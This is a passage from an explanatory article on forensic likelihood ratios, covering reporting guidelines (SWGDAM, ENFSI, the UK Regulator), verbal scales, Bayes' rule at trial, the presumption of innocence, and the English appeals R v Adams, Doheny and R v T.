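In North America, the most detailed rules come from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a group of laboratory scientists and other experts that advises the FBI. SWGDAM (2025) requires laboratories to report a number when they compare a person's DNA with a sample, whichever hypothesis the number supports, unless the result excludes the person. However, SWGDAM supports reporting such numbers only on the question of whose DNA it is. Kennedy and Champod report that SWGDAM considers formal evaluations of the activities that may have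 left the DNA unsuitable for US criminal courts, whereas ENFSI and the Regulator encourage them.

### How precise should the number be?

As the previous section mentioned, the Regulator ties the precision of the ratio to the data behind it:

| Basis for the probabilities | What the expert reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A large, relevant data set of good quality | Two significant figures, or one if the ratio is below 10 | "89 times more probable" |
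| Limited data that another expert can inspect | An order of magnitude and a phrase | "between ten and one hundred times more probable" |
| Experience alone | A phrase, which the Regulator calls a narrative likelihood ratio | "more probable" |

An expert who relies only on experience should report the likelihood ratio in words, because jurors may take a precise number to mean that the expert's knowledge is equally precise. When an expert combines several kinds of data, the weakest determines the form of the report. If a database shows how rare a DNA profile is, but the expert has only experience to judge how the DNA was transferred, the activity-level ratio has to be in words.

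For the glass fragment in the previous section, a report that follows these rules could include this sentence:

> The measured refractive index is about 89 times more probable if the fragment came from the broken window than if it came from some other piece of glass.

The sentence names both hypotheses and gives the probability of the measurement, not of either hypothesis. To guard against the prosecutor's fallacy, the Regulator recommends adding a standard warning that one hypothesis is not necessarily more likely than the other, because that also depends on other evidence, some of which the expert may not have or should not comment on.

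The likelihood ratio for one sample can change with the population that the laboratory uses for comparison. If three populations give ratios of 4, 1 and 0.1, and the laboratory reports only one, SWGDAM says it should report 0.1. Choosing the figure closest to 1 would leave out a result that favours the defendant. Ratios can also be enormous, so a laboratory may cap the figures it reports. SWGDAM recommends a cap of at least a trillion, and warns laboratories not to let anyone mistake it for the point at which identity is certain.

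Some laboratories have also called ratios near 1 "inconclusive", because people who did not contribute to a sample sometimes get ratios slightly above 1 by chance. SWGDAM rejects this practice. These laboratories base the inconclusive range on the highest ratio that any non-contributor gets in their tests, which depends on how many people they test. In SWGDAM's example of a two-person mixture, the highest ratio was 85 among 10,000 non-contributors and 270,000 among a million. A laboratory that ran more tests would therefore have to call more results inconclusive.

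A rule named after Alan Turing gives a better idea of how often chance produces a high ratio. It implies that no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. Each finding that gives such a ratio is at least 1,000 times less probable if the person did not contribute than if they did. The probabilities of all these findings add up to at most 1 if the person contributed, so they add up to at most 1/1,000 if the person did not. SWGDAM suggests that experts can explain the rule to a court, though a listener could easily transpose this figure too.

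### Can words replace the number?

Guidelines disagree about whether experts may report the ratio as a phrase instead of a number. SWGDAM allows a phrase only next to a number. ENFSI allows a number, a phrase or both, but the report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. The Regulator accepts a phrase with no underlying number when the expert has only experience to rely on.

ENFSI requires the expert to assign the probabilities as numbers, calculate the ratio, and only then choose a phrase, so anyone who reads "much more probable" can look up the range on the scale. The Regulator forbids inferring a number from the phrase, because an expert who relies on experience may never have had one in mind. A court that hears a phrase reported under the Regulator's rules has no number to put into Bayes' rule, yet the Regulator still considers the phrase a proper way to report evidence.

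The prohibition may be hard to follow in practice. The Regulator wants experts without data to choose their phrases from the same verbal scale as experts with limited data, and to include the full set of phrases in the report. On that scale, "much more probable" is listed beside "hundreds", so a reader who knows the scale will probably think of hundreds, whatever the expert meant.

### One ratio, three descriptions

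A verbal scale pairs ranges of likelihood ratios with set phrases. Here is how three scales describe the same ratios:

| Likelihood ratio | Regulator | ENFSI | SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no more probable | slightly more probable, or weak support | limited support |
| 50 | more probable | more probable, or moderate support | limited support |
| 500 | much more probable | appreciably more probable, or moderately strong support | moderate support |
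| 5,000 | very much more probable | much more probable, or strong support | moderate support |
| 50,000 | (no phrase) | far more probable, or very strong support | strong support |
| 5 million | (no phrase) | exceedingly more probable, or extremely strong support | very strong support |

The same phrase can stand for different likelihood ratios on different scales. "Much more probable" means hundreds of times more probable on the Regulator's scale and thousands of times more probable on ENFSI's. "Moderate support" means a ratio between 10 and 100 for ENFSI and between 100 and 10,000 for SWGDAM.

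Kennedy and Champod discuss two US cases in which analysts later calculated likelihood ratios for disputed activities. In *Texas v Armstrong* the ratio was about 1,300, which the analysts considered enough to justify earlier testimony that used terms such as "much more likely". ENFSI's scale has almost the same wording for 1,300, but on the Regulator's scale it is "very much more probable". In *Massachusetts v Richardson* the ratio was about 800, which is "appreciably more probable" on ENFSI's scale and "much more probable" on the Regulator's.

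The scales also differ for low ratios. On the Regulator's scale, a finding with a ratio between 1 and 3 does not help to decide between the hypotheses, although the expert may use judgement near the boundary. SWGDAM calls only a ratio of 1 uninformative. The Regulator's rule is questionable because a finding with a ratio of 2, though weak evidence, is still twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and ten independent findings of that strength would together have a ratio of 1,024.

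The same phrase can mean different things even within one country. ENFSI considers it incorrect for a laboratory to use one scale for DNA and another for glass. The Regulator prefers a common scale but lets disciplines develop their own, provided they explain how to interpret them.

### Are verbal scales arbitrary?

Committees chose the boundaries on verbal scales, and their choices differ. Probability theory does not determine whether strong support begins at 1,000 or 10,000. A verbal scale also brings back the cliff-edge effect, because ratios of 999 and 1,001 get different phrases although they are practically the same.

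The usual reply is that the phrases are only labels for ranges. SWGDAM describes verbal scales as conventions reached by consensus, which are useful because they get laboratories to use the same words for the same numbers. ENFSI calls its ranges indicative and asks readers to treat them as a continuum. The boundaries need not be entirely arbitrary. SWGDAM chose its own partly because misleading ratios mostly fall in its "limited support" range, and it does not expect them in its "very strong support" range.

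Where a laboratory sets the boundaries between its verbal categories matters little if the report also gives the likelihood ratio. A court that hears "1,001, which we call strong support" still has the number, even if another laboratory would have called it moderate support. If the court hears only "strong support", what it learns depends on where the laboratory set the boundary. In *R v T*, an English appeal about a shoe mark, one of the court's main concerns seems to have been that the expert gave an opinion in words without disclosing the calculations behind it, according to a commentary that Kennedy and Champod cite.

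The reply also depends on the expert having matched the phrase to the right range. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners chose "strong support" for a pair of images for which the researchers calculated a ratio of about 27. On ENFSI's 2015 scale, a ratio of 27 counts as moderate support, and strong support starts at 1,000.

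## Why does a reported likelihood ratio not oblige a court to calculate?

It may seem that a court that hears a likelihood ratio must come up with prior odds and do the multiplication. The argument that it need not has four steps:

1. The ratio concerns the findings and contains no prior odds. In the burglary, the probability that the blood came from the defendant does not enter the calculation. (If the defence hypothesis covers both a brother and strangers, the expert needs weights for them, but these are not odds between the prosecution and defence hypotheses.)

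2. The expert has neither the other evidence nor the authority to supply the prior odds. These rest on all the information outside the expert's own evidence, as *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* points out. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives the example of a doping case. A DNA scientist can assess how probable the laboratory results are if a urine sample came from the athlete's sister. To assess how probable it is that the sample came from the sister, the scientist would also have to know, for a start, whether the athlete has one. Even an expert who knew the whole case would not be the person to decide it. The Forensic Science Regulator reserves guilt, and proof of every element of an offence, for the fact-finder.

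3. Bayes' rule constrains people who hold numerical probabilities, but it does not require anyone to form them. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, describe the rules of probability as "if-then" statements. If your prior odds are 1 to 10 and your likelihood ratio is 100, then your posterior odds should be 10 to 1. Nothing in the rule fixes the prior odds. A person can also wait until all the evidence is in and go straight to the final odds, without specifying any prior odds or likelihood ratios along the way.

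4. Which way a finding points, and how strongly, can be stated whatever the prior odds are. A ratio of 1,000 multiplies odds of 1 to 10,000 and odds of 1 to 1 by the same factor. A fact-finder can therefore treat the blood as strong evidence that the defendant was its source, and weigh it in words against an alibi or a doubtful eyewitness.

A court can therefore use the ratio in reaching a verdict without stating prior odds. The legal scholar David Kaye calls this kind of reporting an "evidentiary-value approach", in which experts use relative likelihoods to indicate the weight of the evidence (Kaye (2018), in *The Nikumaroro Bones*). Some philosophers, called likelihoodists, go further and hold that the ratio measures evidence without any need for prior probabilities. The argument here requires only that the ratio be the same for people with different prior odds.

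According to *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, DNA analysts in paternity cases quite often supply the prior odds themselves, by assuming that the accused man is as likely as not to be the father. They multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 million becomes a reported probability of 0.999999. They would report the same figure for a man who lived with the mother and for a man who was on another continent when she conceived.

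### Three claims about Bayes' rule

People who say that courts should "use Bayes' rule" may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | What it means in the burglary trial |
|---|---|
| The rule justifies the form of the report | The expert should report the ratio of 1,000, not a probability that the blood is the defendant's |
| The rule is a standard for criticising reasoning | A lawyer can use it to show that a ratio of 1,000 does not make the defendant 99.9% certain to be the source |
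| The rule is a procedure | Each juror must put a number on the prior odds and multiply it by 1,000 |

Only the claim about procedure would oblige a court to calculate, and neither of the others implies it.

Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio whatever the prior odds are, so the ratio is the part of Bayes' rule that depends on the laboratory's findings. That is a good reason for the laboratory to report the ratio, and that reason holds without anyone choosing prior odds. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci quotes the Royal Statistical Society's view that there is "nothing inherently or distinctively 'Bayesian'" about likelihood ratios.

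American evidence law already relies on the same idea. Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence counts evidence as relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. In *Bayes Wars Redivivus* (Park, Tillers et al., 2010), an exchange between evidence scholars, Peter Tillers points out that this amounts to asking whether the likelihood ratio differs from 1, and that the drafters had probably never heard the word "Bayes". Judges can apply the rule without stating prior odds.

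Critics can use the rules of probability to expose a mistake in reasoning even if nobody calculated anything. *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019) gives an example of three probabilities that cannot all be right. In a courtroom version, a judge might think it 80% probable that the defendant was at the house if a neighbour is telling the truth, and 50% probable if she is not, but put the overall probability at 20%. The overall probability has to lie between 50% and 80%, whatever the judge thinks of the neighbour, so a critic can find the error without supplying any new numbers.

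A duty not to contradict Bayes' rule would not require a court to calculate, because a person can go straight to the final odds. Whether calculation is the safest way to avoid mistakes depends on how good the numbers are. Meester doubts that they are good enough for whole cases. When a scholar assigned a likelihood ratio of 5 to one bundle of evidence in a Dutch homicide case, Meester replied by asking why it should not be 2 or 25. In his own casework he uses Bayesian reasoning mainly to help judges with the logic, and uses numbers only if they are well founded and relevant.

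Supporters of likelihood ratios have sometimes failed to separate the claim that experts should report a ratio from the claim that courts should apply Bayes' rule. Robertson and Vignaux, quoted by Lund and Iyer, wrote in 1992 that under Bayes' rule we multiply the prior odds by the ratio, after which the court considers whether the result meets the standard of proof. Aitken writes that the fact-finder has a responsibility to determine a value for the prior odds. A fact-finder who has decided to calculate does have that responsibility, but the mathematics does not impose it on anyone else. Opponents also conflate the two claims when they argue that reporting the ratio makes Bayes' rule necessary, and then object to the rule.

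### What a calculating jury would do

In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed that jurors should calculate using Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their article among the first systematic analyses of how the theorem could help evaluate evidence at trial. Laurence Tribe, then an assistant professor of law at Harvard, attacked the proposal in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971).

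In their invented case, a woman's body is found in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and he had hit her on other occasions. The knife used to kill her has a partial palm print similar to his, of a kind found in one person in a thousand.

Under the proposal, each juror would listen to the other evidence and settle on a probability that the boyfriend used the knife to kill her. An expert would then show the jury a row of figures for a print of this rarity, and each juror would look up the probability that went with their own starting point. These are some of the results, rounded:

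| How common the print is | Starting at 1% | Starting at 25% | Starting at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The multiplication is already done in the table, so jurors don't have to do it. A juror who starts at 25% has prior odds of 1 to 3. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the killer would certainly leave a print, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. The posterior odds are then 1,000 to 3, which is a probability of 99.7%.

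Finkelstein and Fairley conducted an informal survey in which most people would have reached a higher probability with Bayes' rule than without it. They recognised that jurors might be surprised at the strength of the case against a defendant, but thought the evidence justified the result if the jurors had estimated their suspicions correctly.

### Tribe's objections

Tribe doubted that jurors could accurately put numbers on their suspicions. A half-convinced juror might write down 0.33 rather than 0.43 by pure chance, and 0.5 might mean "I have no idea" to one juror and "it was one of these two men" to another. Calculating with such a number gives a misleadingly precise answer.

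He also found a mistake in the palm-print example. Finkelstein and Fairley treated an innocent man's print on the knife as a coincidence, but someone might have framed him by planting a knife he owned. The killer might also have worn gloves or wiped the handle. If the probability of a frame-up is 0.1, and the probability that the killer would leave no recognisable print is also 0.1, the juror who started at 25% should end at 75%, not 99.7%. The numerator of the likelihood ratio falls from 1 to 0.9 and the denominator rises from 0.001 to about 0.101, so the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9.

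Tribe argued that people who calculate tend to leave out what they cannot easily count, so putting numbers on some of the evidence might lead to more errors than putting numbers on none. For the same reason, he expected jurors to concentrate on who held the knife and neglect what the killer intended.

Jurors might also multiply likelihood ratios when they should not. In one of Tribe's examples, a robbery takes fifteen minutes and happens between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Each sighting alone makes his involvement more probable, because it puts him near the scene. Together they clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery. A juror who multiplied by a separate ratio for each sighting would instead find his guilt more probable.

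Tribe's other objections would hold even if the numbers were perfectly accurate. A jury that convicts at a stated probability of 95% announces that it accepts a 1 in 20 chance of punishing an innocent person. All criminal justice systems convict some innocent people, but Tribe saw a moral difference between making unavoidable mistakes and openly accepting a quantified risk in a particular case. He also thought that a trial is partly a ritual for settling conflict, and that verdicts based on formulas would make the law seem alien to the public.

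Most of this criticism is directed at the procedure. Tribe used Bayes' theorem himself to expose the frame-up problem, and wrote that his objection was "not to mathematical analysis as such but to its formal use at trial". So he accepted the rule as a standard for criticism but objected to having jurors apply it.

He did not fully support reporting ratios. He wanted the jury to hear about the matching print, but to hear how rare it was, "if at all", only with a careful explanation that many other people might have similar prints. The frame-up problem also remains when jurors weigh the evidence in words. If they hear "1,000 times more probable" and think the number applies to the killing, when it applies only to the source of the print, they will overrate the evidence just as badly as if they had calculated. To prevent this, the expert should state which level of issue the number addresses,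 as current guidelines require.

The exchange helped start a debate that dominated American evidence scholarship from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In Thompson and Schumann's (1987) summary of one disagreement, Tribe's side feared that jurors would give statistics too much weight, while Finkelstein and Fairley's side feared they would give them too little. In his introduction to *Bayes Wars Redivivus*, Michael Risinger writes that the debate died down because scholars turned to other matters, not because they came to agree. A defence team tried the procedure in the English case *R v Adams*, where a statistician explained Bayes' rule to the jury, but the Court of Appeal rejected its use.

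### Can a court accept a ratio of 1,000 and treat it as 3?

Courts need not calculate, but that doesn't mean they can give a likelihood ratio any weight they like. Suppose a judge sitting without a jury puts the odds that the blood is the defendant's at 1 to 10 before considering the laboratory's finding. The judge accepts the reported ratio of 1,000, then puts the odds at 3 to 10. The judge's effective likelihood ratio is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, which is 3.

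These numbers are inconsistent, because anyone who starts with prior odds of 1 to 10 and accepts a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should arrive at posterior odds of 100 to 1. Lund and Iyer say that prior odds, a likelihood ratio and posterior odds may be called irrational or incoherent if they do not fit together.

The judge might have a good reason for moving so little:

- The judge may doubt the laboratory. To get from 1,000 down to 3 on this ground alone, the judge would have to believe that the laboratory wrongly reports a match about one time in three when the blood is someone else's.
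- The judge may be answering a different question, such as whether the defendant broke the window. Tribe's frame-up example shows how a ratio of 1,000 for one question can become 9 for another.
- The finding may repeat something the judge has already counted. A second test of the same blood for the same feature adds very little to the first, even if each test has a ratio of 1,000 when taken alone.

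But a judge with any of these reasons does not accept that the ratio is 1,000 for the question at hand, given the other evidence. The judge should say so, so that the parties can argue about whether the reason is good.

Most judges state no odds, so nobody can prove that their numbers conflict, but their words still can. Suppose a judgment describes the other evidence about the blood as evenly balanced, accepts the ratio of 1,000 without reservation, and concludes that the source of the blood remains very uncertain. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the ratio leaves about one chance in a thousand that the blood is someone else's. An appeal lawyer could point out the conflict even though the trial judge did no arithmetic.

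### The rest of the evidence still counts

A court that does not calculate still has to consider the prior odds in some form, because a fact-finder who goes straight from "1,000 times more probable" to "sure" commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

To see how much the other evidence has to contribute, start from the end. Suppose a fact-finder would want odds of 99 to 1 before accepting that the blood is the defendant's. One way to arrive at such a figure is to judge that wrongly convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as wrongly acquitting a guilty one. Convicting at a probability of guilt *p* then carries an expected loss of 99 × (1 − *p*), and acquitting carries an expected loss of *p*. Convicting has the smaller loss when *p* is above 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. (This calculation comes from a comment under Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*.)

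With a ratio of 1,000, the other evidence has to supply odds of 99/1,000, or about 1 to 10, which are the odds for one person among eleven who are equally likely to be the source. The fact-finder therefore has to decide whether the other evidence narrows the possible sources to about eleven people, including the defendant. In the trial with no other evidence, the answer is clearly no, because 10,001 people in the town could have left the stain. In the trial with the neighbour, the answer is yes, but only just.

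The stronger the finding, the less the other evidence has to do:

| Likelihood ratio | Prior odds needed to reach 99 to 1 | What the other evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 to 1 | The defendant is already very probably the source |
| 100 | about 1 to 1 | The defendant is about as likely as not to be the source |
| 1,000 | about 1 to 10 | The defendant is one of about eleven equally likely people |
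| 1 million | about 1 to 10,000 | The defendant is one of about 10,000 equally likely people |

In a sense, this does use Bayes' rule, because whoever writes the question has to do a division. But the fact-finder can answer it by considering who had the opportunity, what the neighbour saw and how good the alibi is, and nobody has to invent prior odds.

The figure of 99 is an illustration, and a judge who put this exact question to a jury would be setting a numerical standard of proof. Tribe argued that reasonable doubt is not a number. The commenter who proposed the calculation, a teacher of statistics, reports that students chose different losses for different penalties. For the death penalty, some assigned an infinite loss to convicting an innocent person, so no amount of evidence could be enough to convict. The question is safer as a rough check on whether the case rests too heavily on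 one finding. The question also covers only the source of the blood, not guilt.

### The presumption of innocence

Some lawyers argue that likelihood ratios violate the presumption of innocence. They have made their arguments mainly about software for interpreting DNA mixtures. Sallavaci, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, collects and rejects these arguments.

Contrary to one argument, the expert does not have to assume guilt to calculate the top half of the ratio. The expert assumes each hypothesis in turn, only to work out how probable the finding would be under that hypothesis, and need not believe either. In a DNA case, the prosecution hypothesis is that the defendant contributed DNA to a sample, which alone would not make the defendant guilty. An expert would have to make the same assumption to show that the finding favoured the defence, because calculating a ratio below 1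 also requires the top half.

Another argument is that comparing the two hypotheses as equals replaces proof beyond reasonable doubt with the civil standard, under which the court accepts the more probable account. Sallavaci replies that the expert evaluates only one item of evidence, and the prosecution still has to prove its whole case. In the bloodstain example, a ratio of 1,000 with no other evidence gives a probability of about 9% that the blood is the defendant's, which would not meet even the civil standard.

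The critics' main argument is about prior odds. They think the presumption of innocence requires the jury to start with a probability of guilt of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise, because zero times anything is zero. If the jury starts above zero, they argue, it is presuming guilt. They conclude that the ratio has no place in a criminal trial.

The conclusion does not follow, because a jury can hear the ratio without choosing a starting probability. The argument would fail even if the jury did calculate, because the presumption of innocence cannot mean a starting probability of zero. If it did, no evidence could ever justify a conviction, and there would be no point in holding trials.

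It is harder to say what prior odds a jury should use if it does calculate. Sallavaci quotes Aitken and Taroni, who take "innocent until proven guilty" to mean that, before any evidence, everyone in the relevant population is equally likely to be guilty. In the town, this gives prior odds of 1 to 10,000. But Sallavaci also writes that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial, although not knowing whether someone is guilty does not make guilt 50% probable. With no evidence except the blood, equal odds would give a 99.9% probability that the defendant was the source, compared with 9% with prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

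Tribe thought that starting from the whole population could instead understate the probability of guilt. If a juror treats the defendant as a random American, at odds of 1 to 200 million, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises those odds to only 1 to 200,000, however suspicious the rest of the case is. But the juror must then count the rest of the case as well, and evidence about motive, opportunity and acquaintance with the victim quickly shrinks the population.

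The philosopher Larry Laudan thinks it is a mistake to express the presumption of innocence as a probability. He argues that jurors cannot make themselves believe in a stranger's innocence without evidence, and that they have to decide only whether the prosecution has proved guilt, not whether the defendant is innocent. American judges tell jurors to presume innocence until they are satisfied of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If that were an instruction about belief, jurors would have to ignore the mounting evidence and then suddenly change their minds. For Laudan, the presumption requires jurors to disregard the fact that officials thought the defendant guilty enough to prosecute, and to acknowledge that they have so far seen no proof, and they can do both without choosing a number.

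Tribe himself objected to making jurors state a probability of guilt. He accepted that many jurors may privately suspect that most defendants are guilty, but he saw the presumption of innocence as a commitment to treat the accused as innocent until the jury has heard everything the defence has to offer, not as a factual estimate. Jurors who had to put the probability of guilt at 60% halfway through a trial could hardly keep that commitment. This is a serious objection to making jurors state prior odds, but an expert who reports that a finding is 1,000 times more probable under one hypothesis than under another does not ask jurors to state any.

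## What have courts ruled on likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule?

In 1995 a defence team asked an English jury to use Bayes' rule, roughly as Finkelstein and Fairley had proposed. The Court of Appeal objected, and its reasons still affect how English judges treat numbers from experts, even when no one asks the jury to calculate anything.

### R v Adams: Bayes' rule in the jury room

Only his DNA, which matched the semen, and the fact that he lived locally linked Denis Adams to the rape of a woman he did not know. A prosecution expert put the match probability at 1 in 200 million. According to the Open University's *Bayesian fundamentalism*, the victim had described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37, and she guessed he was 40 to 42. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi that the prosecution did not challenge.

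His lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm all of this. They called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how Bayes' rule combines different kinds of evidence, and the prosecution did not object. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, list the numbers that the jury heard as an illustration:

- Prior odds of 1 to 200,000, which roughly reflected the number of men in the area.
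- The failed identification had a probability of 0.1 if Adams was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/9.
- The alibi had a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/2.

Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 3.6 million before the DNA. The two sides disputed the match probability. The defence argued that 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million might be more appropriate, and the choice makes a great difference:

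| Likelihood ratio for the DNA | Posterior odds on guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | about 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 20 million | about 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 2 million | about 1 to 1.8 | 36% |

The defence used the middle figure in its illustration. Balding (1997), in *Probable cause*, reports that the defence suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1. With the inputs above, that result requires a DNA ratio of about 11 million, so the defence must also have used other values.

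The jury convicted Adams. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because it found that the trial judge had summed up the evidence about Bayes' rule incorrectly. It also said that the jury should never have heard that evidence. In *Regina v Adams*, Lord Justice Rose said that jurors reach conclusions by jointly applying their common sense and knowledge of the world to the evidence, rather than by applying a formula to each piece. He thought it was artificial to put a percentage on one item in isolation. Jurors who broadly agreed about an item's weight might still choose different numbers, and they could presumably resolve the difference only by taking an average that represented nobody's view.

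The point about different numbers is strong. If one juror gives the alibi a ratio of 1/2 and another gives it 1/10, both defensible, the odds in the middle row of the table are 5.6 to 1 for the first juror and about even for the second. The point about averaging is weaker, because jurors have to agree on a verdict but not on the numbers behind it.

Neither side had argued before the Court of Appeal about whether the evidence was admissible, so the court's remarks did not bind the judge at the retrial. This time the prosecution objected, but the judge let the defence explain Bayes' rule again. After consulting the prosecution, the defence gave jurors a form with spaces for their own probabilities, and they also received calculators. The second jury convicted Adams as well.

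He appealed again, and in October 1997 the court dismissed the appeal. It called reliance on this kind of evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment", and ruled that in cases without special features experts should not lead juries to put mathematical values on non-scientific evidence. Balding had warned that few critics of the method could offer a good alternative for jurors who have to reason about probabilities without guidance. The court rejected the procedure but did not stop experts from telling juries how rare a DNA profile is.

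### R v Doheny and Adams: counting the other men

In July 1996, between the two appeals, the Court of Appeal decided *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different defendant named Adams. The court considered how experts and judges should present that rarity, condemned the prosecutor's fallacy and proposed a jury direction. The judge would tell jurors that the scientific evidence indicates that "probably only about four or five males" in a given area could have left the stain, and that the defendant is one of them. The jury must then decide, on all the evidence, whether it is sure that he left it.

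Lord Justice Phillips used the example of a DNA profile shared by 26 men in the United Kingdom to explain why the other evidence matters. If the defendant has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, it is highly improbable that he is the source. If he was near the scene, it is almost incredible that another of the 26 was there, and even slight further evidence linking him to the crime may be enough to convict.

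This reasoning follows Bayes' rule without asking anyone to state prior odds. The number of matching men shows how much the DNA reduces the pool of possible sources, and the alibi or the sighting shows which of them is the likely source. In *R v Lashley*, a later appeal, the only evidence was DNA on a cigarette, and between seven and ten men in the country would have had the profile. Nothing distinguished the defendant from the others, so the probability that the DNA was his was at most about one in seven.

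The direction works less well for very rare profiles. Phillips's example assumes about 26 million men and a match probability of one in a million. With Denis Adams's disputed figures, the expected number of matching men in the same population would be about 13 at 1 in 2 million, 1.3 at 1 in 20 million, and 0.13 at 1 in 200 million. A juror who hears a number below one may conclude that nobody else could have left the stain, although the chance that somebody else did is still 2% in the table above.

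### R v T: a hidden ratio of 100

*R v T* (2010) concerned an expert's own use of a likelihood ratio. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because marks at the scene corresponded to a pair of Nike trainers from his house. Mr Ryder, an examiner at the Forensic Science Service, reported "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks.

His notes contained a calculation that neither his reports nor his testimony mentioned. He took the probability of each correspondence to be about 1 if T's trainers had made the marks, and estimated it as follows if other shoes had:

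| Feature | Probability if other shoes made the marks | Basis | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0.2 | 20% of shoes examined in FSS laboratories had this sole | 5 |
| Size | 0.1 | 3% were size 11 in trade figures, which he raised because marks show size imprecisely | 10 |
| Wear | 0.5 | He judged that wear excluded half the remaining shoes | 2 |
| Damage | 1 | It excluded very few others | 1 |

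The product is 100. On the FSS's verbal scale, ratios from 10 to 100 were "moderate support" and the next range was "moderately strong support". With the unadjusted 3%, the ratio would have been about 333, so Ryder's caution about size affected his wording.

The jury instead heard Ryder say under cross-examination that Nike had distributed 786,000 pairs with this sole over about ten years, that about 3% were size 11, and that about 300 million pairs of sports shoes had been sold in the country in seven or eight years. In *Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calculates that these figures imply a ratio of 13,200, which is much less favourable to T than the calculation the jury did not see.

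Allan Jamieson, an expert for the defence, found the formula when he reviewed Ryder's papers after the trial. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial for two main reasons.

The court held that it is wrong in principle for an expert's report to omit how he reached his conclusion. It said that using likelihood ratios to form an opinion for a jury, without disclosing and debating the process in court, was "contrary to principles of open justice".

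The court also held that the data were too poor for any formula. Nobody knew how many counterfeit pairs there were, and local fashion, discounts and how long people keep their shoes could all change how common a sole was in one area. The court said that experts should not use Bayes' theorem or likelihood ratios outside DNA, except possibly in other fields with a firm statistical base. A footwear examiner could say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and could sometimes go further based on experience, but could not use a formula or the word "scientific".

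The objection about disclosure is hard to answer, but the objection about data is weaker for this opinion than it seems. If every sports shoe in the area had the same sole, the pattern would have no value as evidence and its factor would be 1, but the ratio would still be 20, which is "moderate support" on the FSS's scale. The factor for wear, which rested only on Ryder's judgement, was open to more doubt.

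### Did anyone in R v T use Bayes' rule?

The examiner, Ryder, did not use Bayes' rule to calculate the ratio, although the court wrote of "a Bayesian approach" and the Open University's *Bayesian skepticism* tells students that he did. He never stated prior odds, posterior odds or a probability that T's trainers had made the marks. Shalizi and *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It* (2012) agree on this, though they disagree about the merits of the ruling.

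Forensic scientists were partly to blame, because they had called the use of likelihood ratios "the Bayesian approach". The court relied on the *Adams* rulings as precedent. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, argue that *Adams* does not support the court, since the judges there objected to jurors using Bayes' rule on non-scientific evidence and did not address how experts should form their opinions.

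The court also suggested that with a sufficient database an expert might calculate "the probability of the mark being made by the footwear". Redmayne and colleagues point out that this is the prosecutor's fallacy. The likelihood ratio would have helped the court avoid this mistake.

### The argument over the ruling

Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement protesting the judgment. Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence evaluation*, feared that readers would take the judgment as a rejection of the logical principles for interpreting evidence. James Curran, a forensic statistician who signed the statement, defends Ryder's data in StatsChat's *The use of Bayes’ Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom* (2011). He thinks footwear from criminal investigations is a reasonable population for a mark left at a crime scene, and says Ryder followed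 his profession's guidelines and did not deliberately hide anything. The judges accepted that Ryder was not personally at fault.

Other critics attacked the court's preferred alternative. *If the Shoe Fits* questions how an expert who knows too little to estimate the probability of the marks under each hypothesis can say anything useful about whether the shoe made them. Relying on experience hides the missing data without replacing them. "Could have made" also shares the weakness of "consistent with", and Redmayne and colleagues add that jurors may assume the prosecution would not mention it unless it mattered.

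They compare it with the appeal of Barry George, whom a jury had convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. Evidence on appeal showed that finding the particle was equally probable whether or not he had fired the gun that killed her. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the finding was worthless as evidence, even though it would have been true to say that the particle "could have come from the gun".

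Shalizi defends the ruling, arguing that the judges applied settled law, that they left room for likelihood ratios where good data exist, and that Ryder's numbers gave a false appearance of science to an opinion based on experience. Evidence from the FSS supports the last point. A senior FSS scientist accepted that examiners kept numbers out of reports because they worried about the data, and that the judgement of likelihood rested on experience.

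Another of his arguments is less convincing. He says the ratio would be close to 1 if the alternative were that some other equally worn Nike of the same size and pattern had made the marks. That is correct, but it builds the findings into the defence hypothesis. The same reasoning would make any DNA match worthless, by taking "someone else with the same profile" as the alternative.

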